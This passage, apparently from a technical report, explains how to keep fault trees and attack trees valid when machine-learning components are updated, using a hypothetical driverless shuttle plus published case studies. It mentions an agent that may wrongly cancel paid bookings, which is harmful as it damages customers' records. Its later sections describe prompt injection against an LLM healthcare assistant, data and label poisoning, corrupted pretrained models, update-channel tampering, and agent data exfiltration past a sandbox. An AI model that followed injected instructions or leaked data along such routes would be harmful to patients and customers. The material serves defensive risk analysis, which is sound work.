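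6. Add the countermeasures. Do they act while the shuttle drives, or did they only shape the model beforehand?
7. Mark each place where the tree depends on the configuration. Which configurations can the designers foresee?
8. Write a record for each leaf. What would make its value invalid?

Most of the methods behind these steps come from work on conventional systems, and none of their source studies followed a tree through a series of model updates.

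### One small tree per component

In a classic fault tree, the events that concern one component may lie in branches far apart. In *A New Component Concept for Fault Trees*, Kaiser, Liggesmeyer and Mackel (2004) proposed giving each technical component its own small tree, called a *component fault tree*. This tree has input and output ports as well as gates and basic events. An *output failure mode* is a failure visible to the rest of the system at an output port, such as "no person reported". An *input failure mode* is a failure that arrives from another component, such as "image frozen". Engineers connect the ports to match the connections in the real system, which joins the small trees into one large tree.

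Mathematically, each small tree is a logical function from its input ports and internal events to its output ports. The shuttle's camera detector might have this one:

no person reported = image frozen OR detector misses the person

If a new detector has the same ports, the analyst swaps in a new function and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged. Kaiser and colleagues found that the results match those of a traditional fault tree and existing algorithms still work. In *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020), a component fault tree likewise produced the same minimal cut sets as two other tools.

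The benefit for maintenance is harder to prove. Höfig, Joanni and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reliability and Safety*, compared classic and component fault trees on two anonymised industrial systems. One was a display that combined sensor and GPS data. Its top events were loss, partial loss and error of the position data. After a change, an analyst using classic trees had to work out which of these events it affected, and could easily put a new cause under the topmost OR gate instead of where it belonged. In the component fault tree, partial loss appeared only in the component that combined the data, so the analyst did not have to consider it when the preceding component changed.

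Höfig and colleagues drew these findings from experience and did not measure the effort saved. Certifiers may still want a classic tree, and the one the researchers generated from the second system's components was logically correct but hard to read. Tool support may also be immature. *Component Fault Trees (CFT)*, a manual page for Ansys' safety tool medini analyze, describes the feature as beta and its cut-set calculation as "not yet fully qualified".

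### Boundaries and ports

The boundary of a learned component can enclose the trained model alone, or the model and its *post-processing*, the software that checks or filters the model's output. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) includes both, because a wrong output endangers people only if the post-processing does not compensate for it. This suits a team that always releases the two together, because tests at the outer boundary then cover both. Post-processing that serves several models or changes on its own schedule is better drawn as a separate component. One example is the shuttle's poster map, which can overrule both detectors.

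Burton warns that a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to test. Developers also have to specify what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and how far hidden, and how many wrong results in a row the system can tolerate. Burton writes the resulting agreement as a contract:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

A(i) means that input i meets the assumptions about the surroundings and the rest of the system. M(i) is the component's output, and G means that it meets the guarantee. For the camera detector, the assumptions might be a clean lens and a speed of up to 30 kilometres an hour, and the guarantee might be that the detector reports any person within 25 metres in half a second. An output failure mode is a breach of the guarantee, and its definition can stay the same when the model changes.

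The half-second matters because, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) explain in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, a vehicle can make up for a single missed frame by braking harder afterwards, but a persistent miss can make a collision unavoidable. They therefore adapt fault trees so that the nodes are patterns of errors over time, such as the total time for which a detector loses an obstacle during the approach. They start from a dangerous behaviour of the vehicle and work backwards to the patterns that could produce it. A limit found this way depends on speed and brakes, so it should stay valid when the detector is retrained, but the shuttle's move to faster streets would change it.

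Suppliers sometimes develop a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards from functions that work as built but not well enough, lets them work from documented assumptions about the component's use. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies this to path-planning software. The supplier records the component's weaknesses and the conditions that expose them alongside the assumptions. Whoever maintains the tree can compare the assumptions for two versions before swapping the subtree.

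### When a changed interface defeats the swap

Replacing one subtree is enough only if the ports still carry the same failures with the same meanings. Suppose a new camera detector reports cyclists as a separate class, while the braking software still acts only on "person". The detector may find more people than before, but the shuttle won't brake for anyone on a bicycle. The analyst has to revise both components, adding an output port to the detector and an input port to the braking software for the new failure, "person reported as cyclist", and then trace that failure further up the tree.

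The meaning of a model's outputs can also change while their format stays the same. Burton wants a model's confidence to match its accuracy, so that about 80 per cent of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. If retraining lowers the scores for real people, braking software with a fixed threshold will discard more correct detections, even if the detector ranks objects as well as it did before.

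The swap also fails if developers merge two components into one network, because the boundary between them disappears. It fails if they train two components on the same data, because an ordinary component tree has no port for training data. Even an unchanged component can cause trouble in a new setting. Höfig and colleagues call it "very risky" to reuse a component's tree without considering the changed environment, though they find an old tree useful as a starting point.

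In *Verification of Component Fault Trees using Error Effect Simulations*, Reiter, Zeller and colleagues (2021) point out that a fault tree's assumptions about how failures spread between components are subjective, and they check these assumptions by simulating errors. After each update, the shuttle's team could insert a missed person, a late detection and a wrong "cyclist" label into a simulation of the braking software and compare the result with the tree. This would test the tree's connections but wouldn't measure how often the new detector makes each error.

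### Splitting a component by triggering condition

In the model behind ISO 21448, a weakness leads to a dangerous output only when a *triggering condition* activates it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe a triggering condition as a combination of conditions in the scene. For a missed object, the combination includes the object itself and anything else that contributes to the miss, such as bad weather or the object's unusual appearance.

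In a fault tree, the weakness and its triggering condition are the two inputs of an AND gate. Suppose the shuttle meets fog in 2 per cent of its encounters, and its camera detector misses 10 per cent of people in fog:

P(person missed in fog) = P(fog) × P(miss given fog) = 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002

Fog then accounts for 0.002 of the detector's overall miss rate of 0.005, and clearer weather for the other 0.003. The split separates the miss rate in fog (0.10), which retraining may change, from the share of encounters that happen in fog (0.02), which a new route may change. In a town with fog in 6 per cent of encounters, the overall miss rate would rise to nearly 0.009 without any change to the detector's parameters.

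The second input has to be the miss rate *given* fog. Using the overall rate of 0.005 would make the result twenty times too low. If fog also hindered the lidar, both components would need to be linked to the same fog event. Two separate fog events, each with a probability of 0.02, would make a joint miss in fog look fifty times rarer than it is.

Estimating how much each condition contributes to a failure can help decide which conditions to include as leaves in the fault tree. *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai, 2025) combined a fault tree for failed object detection with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event can depend on others. The analysis identified occlusion (something hiding the object) and bad weather as the main contributors. Given that detection failed, the probability that occlusion was present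 was 58.72 per cent, and the probability of bad weather was 45.76 per cent. These posterior probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent because both conditions can be present at once.

An analyst can use such figures to choose leaves, but not as the leaves' values. If it rained half the time and rain made no difference to the detector, rain would still be present in half of all failures. The analyst therefore has to compare the posterior with how often the condition occurs overall.

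Finer splits also need more test data. Developers can estimate a miss rate for fog from 400 test encounters, but perhaps only four of those encounters involve a wheelchair at night. It makes sense to stop splitting when a new leaf would have too little evidence, unless a countermeasure or another component depends on that condition. Splitting the network itself into leaves is a bad idea because, as Salay and colleagues noted, retraining can rearrange its internal parts.

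### Component Fault and Deficiency Trees

Marc Zeller, a safety engineer at Siemens, extended component fault trees to cover deficiencies and countermeasures. Zeller, in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, defines an ordinary component fault tree as a tuple, or ordered list, with six parts:

(IFM, OFM, B, G, SubCFT, C)

IFM and OFM are the sets of input and output failure modes, B the basic events and G the gates. SubCFT stands for the smaller component trees inside this one, and C for the connections. A *Component Fault and Deficiency Tree* (CFDT) has eight parts:

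(IFM, OFM, B, D, M, G, SubCFDT, C′)

A CFDT adds deficiencies (D) and countermeasures against failures or deficiencies (M). The smaller trees inside it are also CFDTs, and C′ differs from C because it must also connect the new elements.

A patent on the method, *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024), includes an example of a single component. An OR gate combines a hardware failure with the deficiencies of a machine-learning algorithm. An AND gate then combines the OR gate's output with a countermeasure, a run-time check on the robustness of the model's output. The countermeasure has to enter the AND gate as the event that the check fails, since a problem gets through only if it occurs and the check doesn't catch it. If the check caught 90 per cent of the shuttle's camera misses in fog, the probability of an uncaught miss would fall from 0.002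 to 0.0002. The 90 per cent figure would need retesting after retraining, because the new detector might make kinds of errors that the check cannot recognise.

The patent also treats extra training data as a countermeasure. Extra data lower the miss rate of the deficiency itself, so an analyst who enters the lower rate and also adds an event for the extra data counts the benefit twice.

Zeller tried the method on the PANORover, a self-driving toy vehicle. In *PANORover*, Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck explain that a person steers it by remote control, but it can override the driver and brake for an obstacle. One control unit runs the motors and reads the distance sensors, which are infrared in that paper but ultrasonic in Zeller's own account. A second unit analyses camera images with a neural network, combines the results with the distance readings and decides how to react.

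The analysis covered two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop. Zeller's account describes four stages:

1. The engineers modelled the vehicle's physical architecture in Capella, a systems-engineering tool.
2. They gave each component in that model a fault and deficiency tree, working back from the actuators to the sensors.
3. They searched the connected trees for combinations of failures and deficiencies that lead to a hazard.
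4. They used these cut sets to see where a countermeasure was missing.

Zeller concludes that the method is feasible. Different experts could build the trees for different components and join them afterwards, and storing the trees inside the architecture model helped keep them consistent with it. This is good evidence that a fault tree can include a neural network's deficiencies alongside ordinary hardware faults.

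Zeller's analysis is much weaker evidence about updates. Zeller doesn't report retraining the network or replacing its subtree, so the maintenance advantage is inferred from the tree's modular structure. The analysis was also purely qualitative. The patent describes assigning probabilities to deficiencies and calculating with known algorithms, while Zeller writes that no approach for quantifying the deficiencies is available yet. Both can be right, because the calculation is the same as for any fault tree, but trustworthy probabilities are hard to find.

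Zeller also suggests that it is sometimes better to represent a weakness and its triggering condition as separate elements than as one "deficiency" event. Separate elements are usually better in a tree that has to stay valid when the model is updated, as the fog example suggests, because the model and the weather change independently.

### Which training causes need a leaf

Burton's causal model starts further back, with the causes of a weakness, and follows them through to a failure:

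1. A limitation in the training data or the model's architecture causes a weakness in the trained model.
2. A triggering condition in the input exposes the weakness.
3. The model gives a wrong output.
4. The post-processing does not compensate for it.
5. The system can now act unsafely.

The first item should not be a leaf because, unlike the others, it has no probability per encounter. If the training data contain few people in wheelchairs, that is true of release 2 on every trip. On a given trip, the shuttle may or may not meet someone in a wheelchair, and if it does, it may or may not detect them.

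The model suggests a rule for which causes belong in a fault tree, though Burton doesn't say which do. A training cause needs its own branch if it weakens more than one component, or if some countermeasure acts on that cause alone. The branch should contain the triggering condition and the resulting miss. Other training causes can go in the record of the leaf they affect.

By this rule, the gap in the shuttle's shared recordings needs a branch because it affects both detectors. Wrong labels that only the camera detector learned from don't need one, because that detector's measured miss rate already includes their effect. The same is true of a network that is too small for its task. If the streets have changed since the developers collected their data, the analyst should measure the affected leaves again rather than add a leaf called "data out of date", which couldn't be given a clear value.

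An analyst can start from a checklist to find candidates. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, used a list of about twenty concerns for an obstacle detector on a driverless regional train, among them biased data, wrong labels and unrepresentative data. They assigned each concern to the stage of development where engineers could produce evidence about it. The project could not show that its countermeasures were sufficient for several concerns, including the gap between synthetic and real data and unreliability in rare "corner cases". A leaf that depends on such a concern should have a conservative value, even if the average test results look good.

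### What to record for each leaf

A value of 0.10 is of little use after an update if nobody knows which model it belongs to. For the shuttle's leaf "camera detector misses a person, given fog", the record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaning | No report within half a second of a person coming within 25 metres |
| Model version | Camera detector from release 2, with its confidence threshold |
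| Data version | The shared recordings as they stood at training, and the separate test recordings |
| Test evidence | 40 misses in 400 test encounters in fog |
| Operating conditions | Present route, up to 30 kilometres an hour, visibility below 200 metres |
| Assumptions about other parts | Clean lens, camera switched on |
| Known training causes | Few foggy scenes recorded at night |
| Shared with | No other component |

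The evidence in this record follows Burton's formula for a measured failure rate:

λ = (test inputs that meet the assumptions but break the guarantee) ÷ (test inputs that meet the assumptions)

Here that is 40 ÷ 400 = 0.10. The formula weights every test input equally, so the result depends on the mix of inputs. Developers often collect extra examples of difficult scenes. If 20 per cent of the shuttle's test encounters took place in fog, compared with 2 per cent on the road, the pooled miss rate would be about 0.022, more than four times the real 0.005. Keeping separate records for fog and clear weather avoids this error. Burton cautions that developers can never fully know the distribution of inputs on the road, so even a well-documented rate is an approximation.

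An analyst needs the operating conditions and assumptions when the model has stayed the same but its use has changed. These are probably the fields people will most want to leave out, since they seem obvious when someone first draws the tree.

### Variation points

Some structural changes are predictable. The shuttle's designers know that it will switch off its camera in heavy rain, so they can draw both arrangements in advance. A *configurable fault tree* combines several ordinary fault trees in one diagram. At each *variation point*, the system's configuration determines which branch applies. Once an analyst chooses a configuration, an ordinary fault tree remains, and the analyst can use the usual calculations.

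Configurable fault trees come from work on conventional hardware and software, such as servers. Applying them to learned components is a fairly safe inference, because choosing a branch works the same way whatever the leaves contain. The idea also fits component fault trees. *Variability Management of Safety and Reliability Models* (Gómez, Liggesmeyer and Sutor, 2010) addresses how to reuse these trees systematically across similar systems.

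The number of configurations can grow quickly. Ten independent on-off choices give 1,024 possible trees. Dibaei Asl, Hielscher and German (2025), in *Safety and Reliability of Product Lines with Fault Tree Analysis*, note that the many variants in a product line make the analysis slower and more complex. Designers can reduce the number of trees by excluding combinations that the system's software prevents, but the analysis then depends on the software doing so.

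### The shuttle tree redrawn

For release 3, the shuttle's tree now has a component for each detector, one for the map and one for the brakes, with a variation point for the camera:

- **Shuttle does not brake for a person ahead** (OR): 0.00131 with the camera on, 0.0103 with it off
  - No detector reports the person (variation point)
    - Camera on (AND): 0.001
      - Camera component reports no person: 0.005
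      - Lidar component reports no person: 0.01
    - Camera off in heavy rain: 0.01
      - Lidar component reports no person: 0.01
  - Map component suppresses the detection: 0.0003
  - Brake component fails: 0.00001

The detectors have their own small trees, and a further component represents the data that they share:

- **Camera component reports no person** (OR): 0.005
  - Shared weakness, from the shared-data component: 0.00096
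  - Person missed in fog (AND): 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002
  - Other misses: 0.00204
- **Lidar component reports no person** (OR): 0.01
  - Shared weakness, from the shared-data component: 0.00096
  - Other misses: 0.00904
- **Shared-data component** (AND): 0.004 × 0.24 = 0.00096
  - Person ahead uses a wheelchair: 0.004
  - Neither detector recognises a person in a wheelchair: 0.24

The shared training data can be modelled in the same way as shared hardware. *Combination of component fault trees and Markov chains* (2021) gives an example in which two identical processors depend on one power supply, and it models the power supply as a separate component. Treating training data this way extends the method, because the data are not part of the vehicle. The extension makes the detectors' dependence on the data visible in the diagram, and the same link shows where an attacker who corrupted the recordings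 could reach both detectors.

The analyst has to treat the shared weakness as one event. With the camera on, the probability that both detectors miss is about 0.00096 + (0.00404 × 0.00904), or 0.001. Multiplying the two detector components' total miss probabilities would give 0.00005 and repeat the mistake of release 2. If the developers later trained the detectors on separate recordings, the analyst would replace both detector components, remove the shared-data component and test how often the new pair still failed together.

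Switching off the camera makes a failure nearly eight times as likely, even if rain does not affect the lidar. The lidar's 0.01 is an average over all weather, so the heavy-rain branch should have its own measured value before anyone relies on it. If one encounter in twenty happened in heavy rain, the overall probability would be 0.95 × 0.00131 + 0.05 × 0.0103, or about 0.0018, and the heavy-rain encounters would contribute nearly 30 per cent of it.

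The software that calculates the tree must also account for the variation point. *Variant Prioritization Using Solution-Space Knowledge* (Güthing, 2025) describes an approach to attack-fault trees with variants. The current analyses in that approach treat a model containing every variant's parts as if it were one variant. For the shuttle, they would treat the camera as both on and off. The lidar detector would appear to be a single point of failure in dry weather too, and the total would always be 0.0103.

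A variation point covers only the configurations that somebody has listed. If mud covers the lidar while the camera is off in the rain, the shuttle has no working detector, and neither branch describes that. A cautious analyst can add a third branch for any other configuration, with a failure probability of 1, and the designers can make the shuttle stop whenever that branch applies. This works only if the shuttle can detect that its configuration is not on the list. A third branch would not have helped with the poster map, because the release 1 tree would have had no map in it even if it had listed every switch setting. When the design changes in that way, someone has to notice and add the new component to the tree, by hand or with a tool that revises the tree.

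## Building an attack tree that covers data, model and update channel

The redrawn fault tree covers the shuttle and the recordings that its detectors share. An attack tree needs a wider boundary, because an attacker can change what a model learns, or which model the vehicle runs, without going near the vehicle. For example, the staged street scenes made release 3 cheap to attack.

Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, advise analysts to include data collection in their diagrams even for a pretrained model, where another company may have collected the data out of sight. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists third-party software, model interfaces, training-data pipelines and pretraining artefacts as common starting points for attacks on machine learning, and most of these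 lie outside the finished product.

### Attacks that start outside the product

With the wider boundary, the shuttle's attack tree has six main branches. Each is listed here with the conditions that must hold before the attack is possible:

- **Shuttle ignores an obstacle** (OR)
  - Deceive the detectors on the road: the attacker can change what the sensors see.
  - Corrupt the recordings: the attacker can influence a data source, the developers retrain on it, and their checks let the false data through.
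  - Corrupt the labels: the attacker can reach a labeller, and reviewers miss the false labels.
  - Supply a corrupted pretrained model: the developers build on a model from outside.
  - Exploit feedback: reports from passengers or staff influence the next round of training, and the attacker can submit such reports.
  - Tamper with the update channel: the attacker can change the model, or the software around it, between the developers' tests and the vehicle.

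*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) describes two ways a corrupted pretrained model can enter a product. Developers may use the model directly, or they may use it as a checkpoint, a saved state from which they continue training. In the second case, the developers' own data can be clean, so checking those data would not rule out this branch of the attack tree.

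The update channel has several entry points of its own. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey about devices that connect to the brain, lists the registries from which devices fetch new models, the infrastructure that runs the models, and the pipelines that retrain them on users' data. An attacker with access to any of these could substitute a malicious version or degrade the model gradually through retraining. Signing the released file helps against substitution but not against corrupted retraining, because the developers would sign the corrupted model themselves.

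Even against substitution, a signature that covers only the model's weights (its learned parameters) is not enough. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who leaves the weights intact and alters the code packaged with them. An analyst who marks "replace the model" as closed because the vehicle checks the weights should therefore add a leaf for that code.

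The feasibility of these branches, like Schneier's costs, depends on who is attacking. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) scores attacks on learned models from a questionnaire about the system, which its owner fills in separately for each type of attacker. It produces a ranked list of attacks rather than a tree, but scoring separately for each type of attacker also suits a tree's leaves.

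### A healthcare assistant and three attacker goals

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) gives one of the fullest examples of a scored tree for a system with a language model. The system is a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. An *orchestrator*, the software that plans tasks and calls other tools, connects the model to a web application, patient records and outside services such as translators. Nagaraja and Bahsi analysed a representative design at an early stage of development, so their scores are estimates, not results from attacks on a running system.

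They drew a separate tree for each of three attacker goals:

- interfere with medical procedures, for instance by making the assistant give unsafe advice
- leak patients' records
- disrupt access to the records.

Every attack path has three parts. The *precondition* is what must already have gone wrong, the *execution* is the attack it makes possible, and the *impact* is the harm at the root of the tree. In *prompt injection*, for example, an attacker gets a language model to follow instructions placed in its input. The precondition is some control over that input, the execution is delivering the instructions, and the impact might be a wrong diagnosis.

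The trees use OR and AND gates, plus an ordered AND that joins each set of preconditions to its execution step, because the attacker must meet the preconditions first. The same precondition, such as a hijacked user session, can appear under several goals, so Nagaraja and Bahsi put the impact only at the root, which lets them reuse the subtree. This should also help with maintenance, since an analyst who revises a shared subtree after an update corrects every path that uses it.

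The model tampering branch covers poisoned training data, model replacement and model theft. For poisoning, the paper lists access to the training data or pipeline, scheduled retraining and weak data filtering, and joins them with "or". Nagaraja and Bahsi's companion paper, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), joins the same three conditions with AND, which makes more sense because poisoning works only if an attacker can alter the training data and the model is then retrained on it.

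The gate type matters when the system changes because, under an AND gate, a hospital that starts fine-tuning a previously fixed model can make an infeasible branch feasible. The companion paper similarly revises the assumption in earlier threat modelling that the hospital would only run the model. Adding fine-tuning enlarged the attack surface.

### Passing CVSS scores up the tree

For the leaf values, Nagaraja and Bahsi use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to rate the severity of software flaws. Its exploitability score rates how easy a flaw is to exploit. In version 3.1, for attacks that stay within one security domain, the formula is:

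E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV depends on where the attacker has to be, AC on the complexity of the attack, PR on the privileges the attacker needs, and UI on whether another person has to take part. An attack over the network with low complexity, no privileges and no help from a user scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the highest possible score. High complexity replaces 0.77 with 0.44 and lowers the score to 2.22.

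To score a leaf, they find a published software flaw that resembles the attack step and reuse its rating. An OR gate takes the highest score among its inputs, because the attacker chooses the easiest. Both kinds of AND gate take the lowest, because they assume the hardest step determines the difficulty. Five equally hard steps therefore get the same score as one, whereas Schneier's rule for costs would add up the cost of each step.

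The prompt-injection path has five alternative preconditions:

- hijack a user's device: 3.89
- hijack a user's account: 2.84
- be a malicious user: 2.84
- intercept the web session: 2.22
- steal a session or access key: 2.07.

The OR gate gives 3.89. Delivering the instructions also scores 3.89, so the whole path does too. Adding an impact of 3.60 at the root for a serious loss of integrity gives 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5 out of 10.

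Without any defences, 13 of the 15 main branches under the three goals scored 7.5. The exceptions were interception of web traffic, at 5.9, and flooding the system with prompts, at 6.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi then recalculated two paths under the medical goal, prompt injection and manipulation of the orchestrator, with different sets of defences. The table gives exploitability first and the overall score in brackets.

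| Defences added | Prompt injection | Manipulation of the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 (7.5) | 3.89 (7.5) |
| Against the major preconditions only | 2.84 (6.5) | 2.84 (6.5) |
| Against all preconditions | 1.62 (5.3) | 1.62 (5.3) |
| Against execution only | 2.22 (5.9) | 1.62 (5.3) |
| Against both | 1.62 (5.3) | 1.62 (5.3) |

For prompt injection, protecting only users' devices leaves the attacker with easy alternatives, such as a hijacked account. Protecting every entry point helps more, as does making the model's input harder to abuse. The final row adds human approval of high-impact actions to the protected preconditions, but the score stays at 1.62 because the preconditions already set the minimum. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a warning against redundant controls. They still value the approval step as a safeguard, and a hospital would be unwise to drop it just because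 the score didn't change.

These reductions are modelling assumptions, and nobody measured how much less often an attack succeeded. Strong authentication, for example, counts as raising the privileges an attacker needs from low to high.

The rule for setting the execution step's complexity could also mislead whoever maintains the tree. The step takes the complexity level of the majority of its preconditions, and a tie counts as high. Once users' devices have protection, three of the five preconditions have low complexity and two have high. Suppose an update adds a sixth precondition that gives the attacker another way in, with high complexity and a score of 2.22. The tie lowers the execution score from 3.89 to 2.22 and the path score from 2.84 to 2.22, so the attack looks harder even though the attacker has gained an option. The tie rule understates the risk here, although Nagaraja and Bahsi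 call it conservative. A safer method is to score each precondition together with the execution step that follows from it, and then take the highest result.

The paper's conclusion mentions that the framework supports updates and reruns, but the paper gives no procedure for deciding which leaves an update affects. In practice, the framework provides a single assessment that an analyst can repeat. The companion paper does warn that the most likely attack path can change. For instance, if developers harden the prompt interface, poisoning or session hijacking may become the main danger.

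### Do CVSS scores suit attacks on language models?

CVSS was designed for technical flaws in software, but many attacks on language models change the model's decisions without exploiting such a flaw. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested whether four established scoring systems, including CVSS, could tell these attacks apart. They scored 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types, and found little variation in the scores. All eight evasion attacks, which use altered inputs to mislead a model, had the same CVSS ratings except for complexity, so five scored 7.5 and three scored 5.9.

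Their evidence has weaknesses. The scores are averages of ratings by three language models, and although the researchers checked the models' reasoning, one model at first gave two different attacks identical scores. CVSS also did better on prompt injection, where the eight attacks scored from 5.9 to 9.3. But the basic complaint is sound, because a formula with four factors, each limited to a few values, cannot make fine distinctions.

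Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that the problem arises when analysts score attacks in isolation. In a tree, the scores belong to whole paths through a system, and the tree shows where each path is weak. They attribute the cluster at 7.5 to their choice of easily reached, high-impact attacks with no defences in place. They argue that the change in a score when someone adds a defence matters more. They concede that CVSS 3.1 gives similar scores to different attacks on language models, and suggest trying version 4.0.

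The reply works for comparing defences, as the table shows, but not for ranking undefended paths, since 13 of the 15 are tied. It also leaves a problem for maintenance, because a CVSS score may not change when the model does. If the old model followed injected instructions in 5 per cent of attempts and the new one follows them in 40 per cent, the attacker's location, privileges and need for help are still the same, and the analyst may well rate the complexity as low in both cases. The score then stays at 3.89 while attacks succeed eight times as often. A tree with CVSS leaves therefore needs a separate measured success rate for any step that depends on how the model behaves.

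### Deriving branches from data flows

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, use a more systematic way to find the branches in the first place. They start with a *data flow diagram*, which shows a system's processes, data stores and outside parties, and the data that pass between them. The diagram also marks *trust boundaries*, the lines where data cross between parts that the owner trusts to different degrees. The analysis has four stages:

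1. Draw the diagram and list the assets, such as databases and passwords.
2. Ask the system's owner how bad it would be for each asset to leak, suffer unauthorised changes or become unavailable.
3. Turn each serious outcome into the root of a tree, and break it down into the attacker's objectives, the known techniques for each objective, and the places in this system where each technique could work.
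4. Rate the likelihood of each leaf as low, moderate or high, given the attacker's skill and the existing controls.

The analyst takes the highest likelihood within each objective and, where several objectives must all succeed, uses the lowest of their likelihoods. The analyst then combines likelihood with impact to get a risk score from 1 to 9.

The case study is OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent. In the scenario, a developer who runs an online booking business lets the agent read customers' e-mails, run commands, browse the web, send messages and query the live database. A dishonest customer who wants other customers' data has to both manipulate the agent and get the data out of the system. Manipulation is hard to prevent because the agent is supposed to read customers' e-mails. The risk is 9.

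Running the agent's commands in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment without network access, leaves the risk at 9. The sandbox blocks one route out, but the messaging tool runs outside it. Limiting who can receive e-mails and cleaning the agent's outgoing messages close the remaining routes and lower the risk to 3. An analyst who drew "sandbox" as a countermeasure above the whole branch would miss the routes that remain open.

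The case study shows how new branches appear when an agent gains abilities:

- **A tool.** A browser lets instructions from web pages reach the agent, and a messaging tool gives data a way out. An e-mail plugin does both.
- **A memory.** An attacker can corrupt what the agent stores, so that one successful attack influences later sessions.
- **A permission.** Access to the database lets a manipulated agent overload it with expensive queries, a risk of 9 that falls to 3 with limits on queries. Permission to write adds the corruption of bookings.

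Bookings can be corrupted without an attacker. If the developer asks the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings, the agent may cancel paid ones too. Van hamme and colleagues draw such accidents in the same form as attacks, but replace manipulation with unexpected model behaviour. They rate this risk at 6, or 3 if the agent can only read the database.

These ratings suggest which parts of a tree will stay valid after a model update. The score of 6 assumes a moderate likelihood that the model writes a wrong query. If that likelihood became high with a new model, the risk would rise to 9. With read-only access, it would stay at 3 however badly the new model behaved. Controls that limit what an agent can do should therefore remain effective for longer than controls that rely on the model behaving well, although the study did not test this by changing the model.

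MATRA also gives a single assessment. Van hamme and colleagues point out that its hierarchy makes gaps easy to locate, since an analyst can trace a newly discovered technique to the objectives and outcomes it affects. The data flow diagram could also help locate gaps after an update, because a new tool appears as a new arrow. But retraining the model on different data would leave the diagram unchanged unless the analyst had included the training pipeline. OpenClaw's developer gets the model from an outside provider, and the diagram covers the agent in use.

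### Attack graphs generated from rules

An *attack graph* shows how an attacker can move from one weakness to the next. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, generate such graphs for applications in which several AI agents work together. They describe the application as a list of facts, such as which agents exchange data, which model each agent uses and which attacks work on that model. Software then applies rules to the facts. One rule, for instance, marks an agent as vulnerable to prompt injection if:

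- it receives input from users,
- its model has a recorded weakness to the attack, and
- it has no filter on its input.

Another rule uses that result to determine whether the next agent is vulnerable, and so on until the attacker reaches a goal. Gandhi and colleagues tried this on a trip planner and an automatic e-mail responder. In the trip planner, the graph linked weaknesses in three agents into a path that ended with an itinerary sending the traveller somewhere dangerous. The graphs contained every attack the researchers had demonstrated, but this is a limited test because they had written rules for those same attack scenarios.

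Of the three methods, ATAG comes closest to providing for a model update. Its vulnerability database identifies each record partly by model version, so an analyst can change the model named in the facts and regenerate the graph. Gandhi and colleagues argue that this kind of tool can support continuous assessment. However, their case studies do not include a model change, as every agent in both applications used GPT-4o-mini.

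The database was also small at publication, with 44 records for 37 model versions. If a new version has no record, the rule for prompt injection cannot apply, and the path disappears from the graph. An untested model would then look safer than a tested one. To avoid this, an analyst could copy the weaknesses recorded for the old version to the new one and remove each only after a test shows it is gone.

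Analysts still have to judge where to draw the boundary when a tool generates the attack tree. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) generates attack trees from a code repository and requires experts to review the results before production use. A repository may not show who labels the training images, so the reviewers would have to add a branch for labelling.

### Which leaves expire

None of these methods attaches an expiry condition to a leaf. An analyst can add one to the leaf's record, next to the model version and test evidence. The conditions below follow from the preconditions of the attacks, and no study has tested them as a set. An expired leaf's value may still be right, but someone has to check it before using it again.

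| Leaf | Expires on | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| An altered object deceives a detector | Model update; news of a new attack | Success rate against the new version |
| Injected instructions change what an agent does | Model update; permission change; news of a new attack | Success rate with the agent's present tools |
| A filter fails to catch injected instructions | Model update; news of a new attack | Whether the filter recognises attacks that work on the present model |
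| An attacker corrupts the training recordings | Data-source change; news of a new attack | Who can influence the source, at what cost, and how often retraining takes place |
| An attacker corrupts the labels | Data-source change; permission change | Who can label, and who reviews the work |
| A pretrained model arrives already corrupted | Model update; news of a new attack | Where the new base model came from |
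| The model reveals private training data | Model update; data-source change; news of a new attack | Whether the data include private records, and whether the model reproduces them |
| An attacker replaces the model or its surrounding code | Permission change; news of a new attack | Who can publish a release, and which files the signature covers |
| A manipulated agent sends data out | Permission change | Every tool that can send anything, including those outside the sandbox |
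| An attacker corrupts an agent's memory | Model update; permission change | What the agent can store, and which later sessions use it |
| An agent damages records without an attacker | Model update; permission change | How often the new version makes wrong changes, and what it can write to |

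## Finding out what an update has changed

An expiry condition such as "permission change" works only if whoever maintains the tree hears that a permission has changed. At Boeing, MCAS became more powerful without the knowledge of key certification engineers, so it is risky to rely on word of mouth. A team can instead go through the same six steps for every release:

1. Write down what changed.
2. Trace each change to the leaves, gates and top events it could affect.
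3. Run the old and new models on the same cases.
4. Count how often redundant components fail together.
5. Compare the inputs, outputs and permissions of the two releases.
6. Classify each finding as a change in a leaf's value, in the dependence between leaves, in the structure, or in the meaning of the top event.

Researchers have tried the comparisons in steps 3 and 4 on learned components, but linking the results to a tree is an inference.

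### The change record

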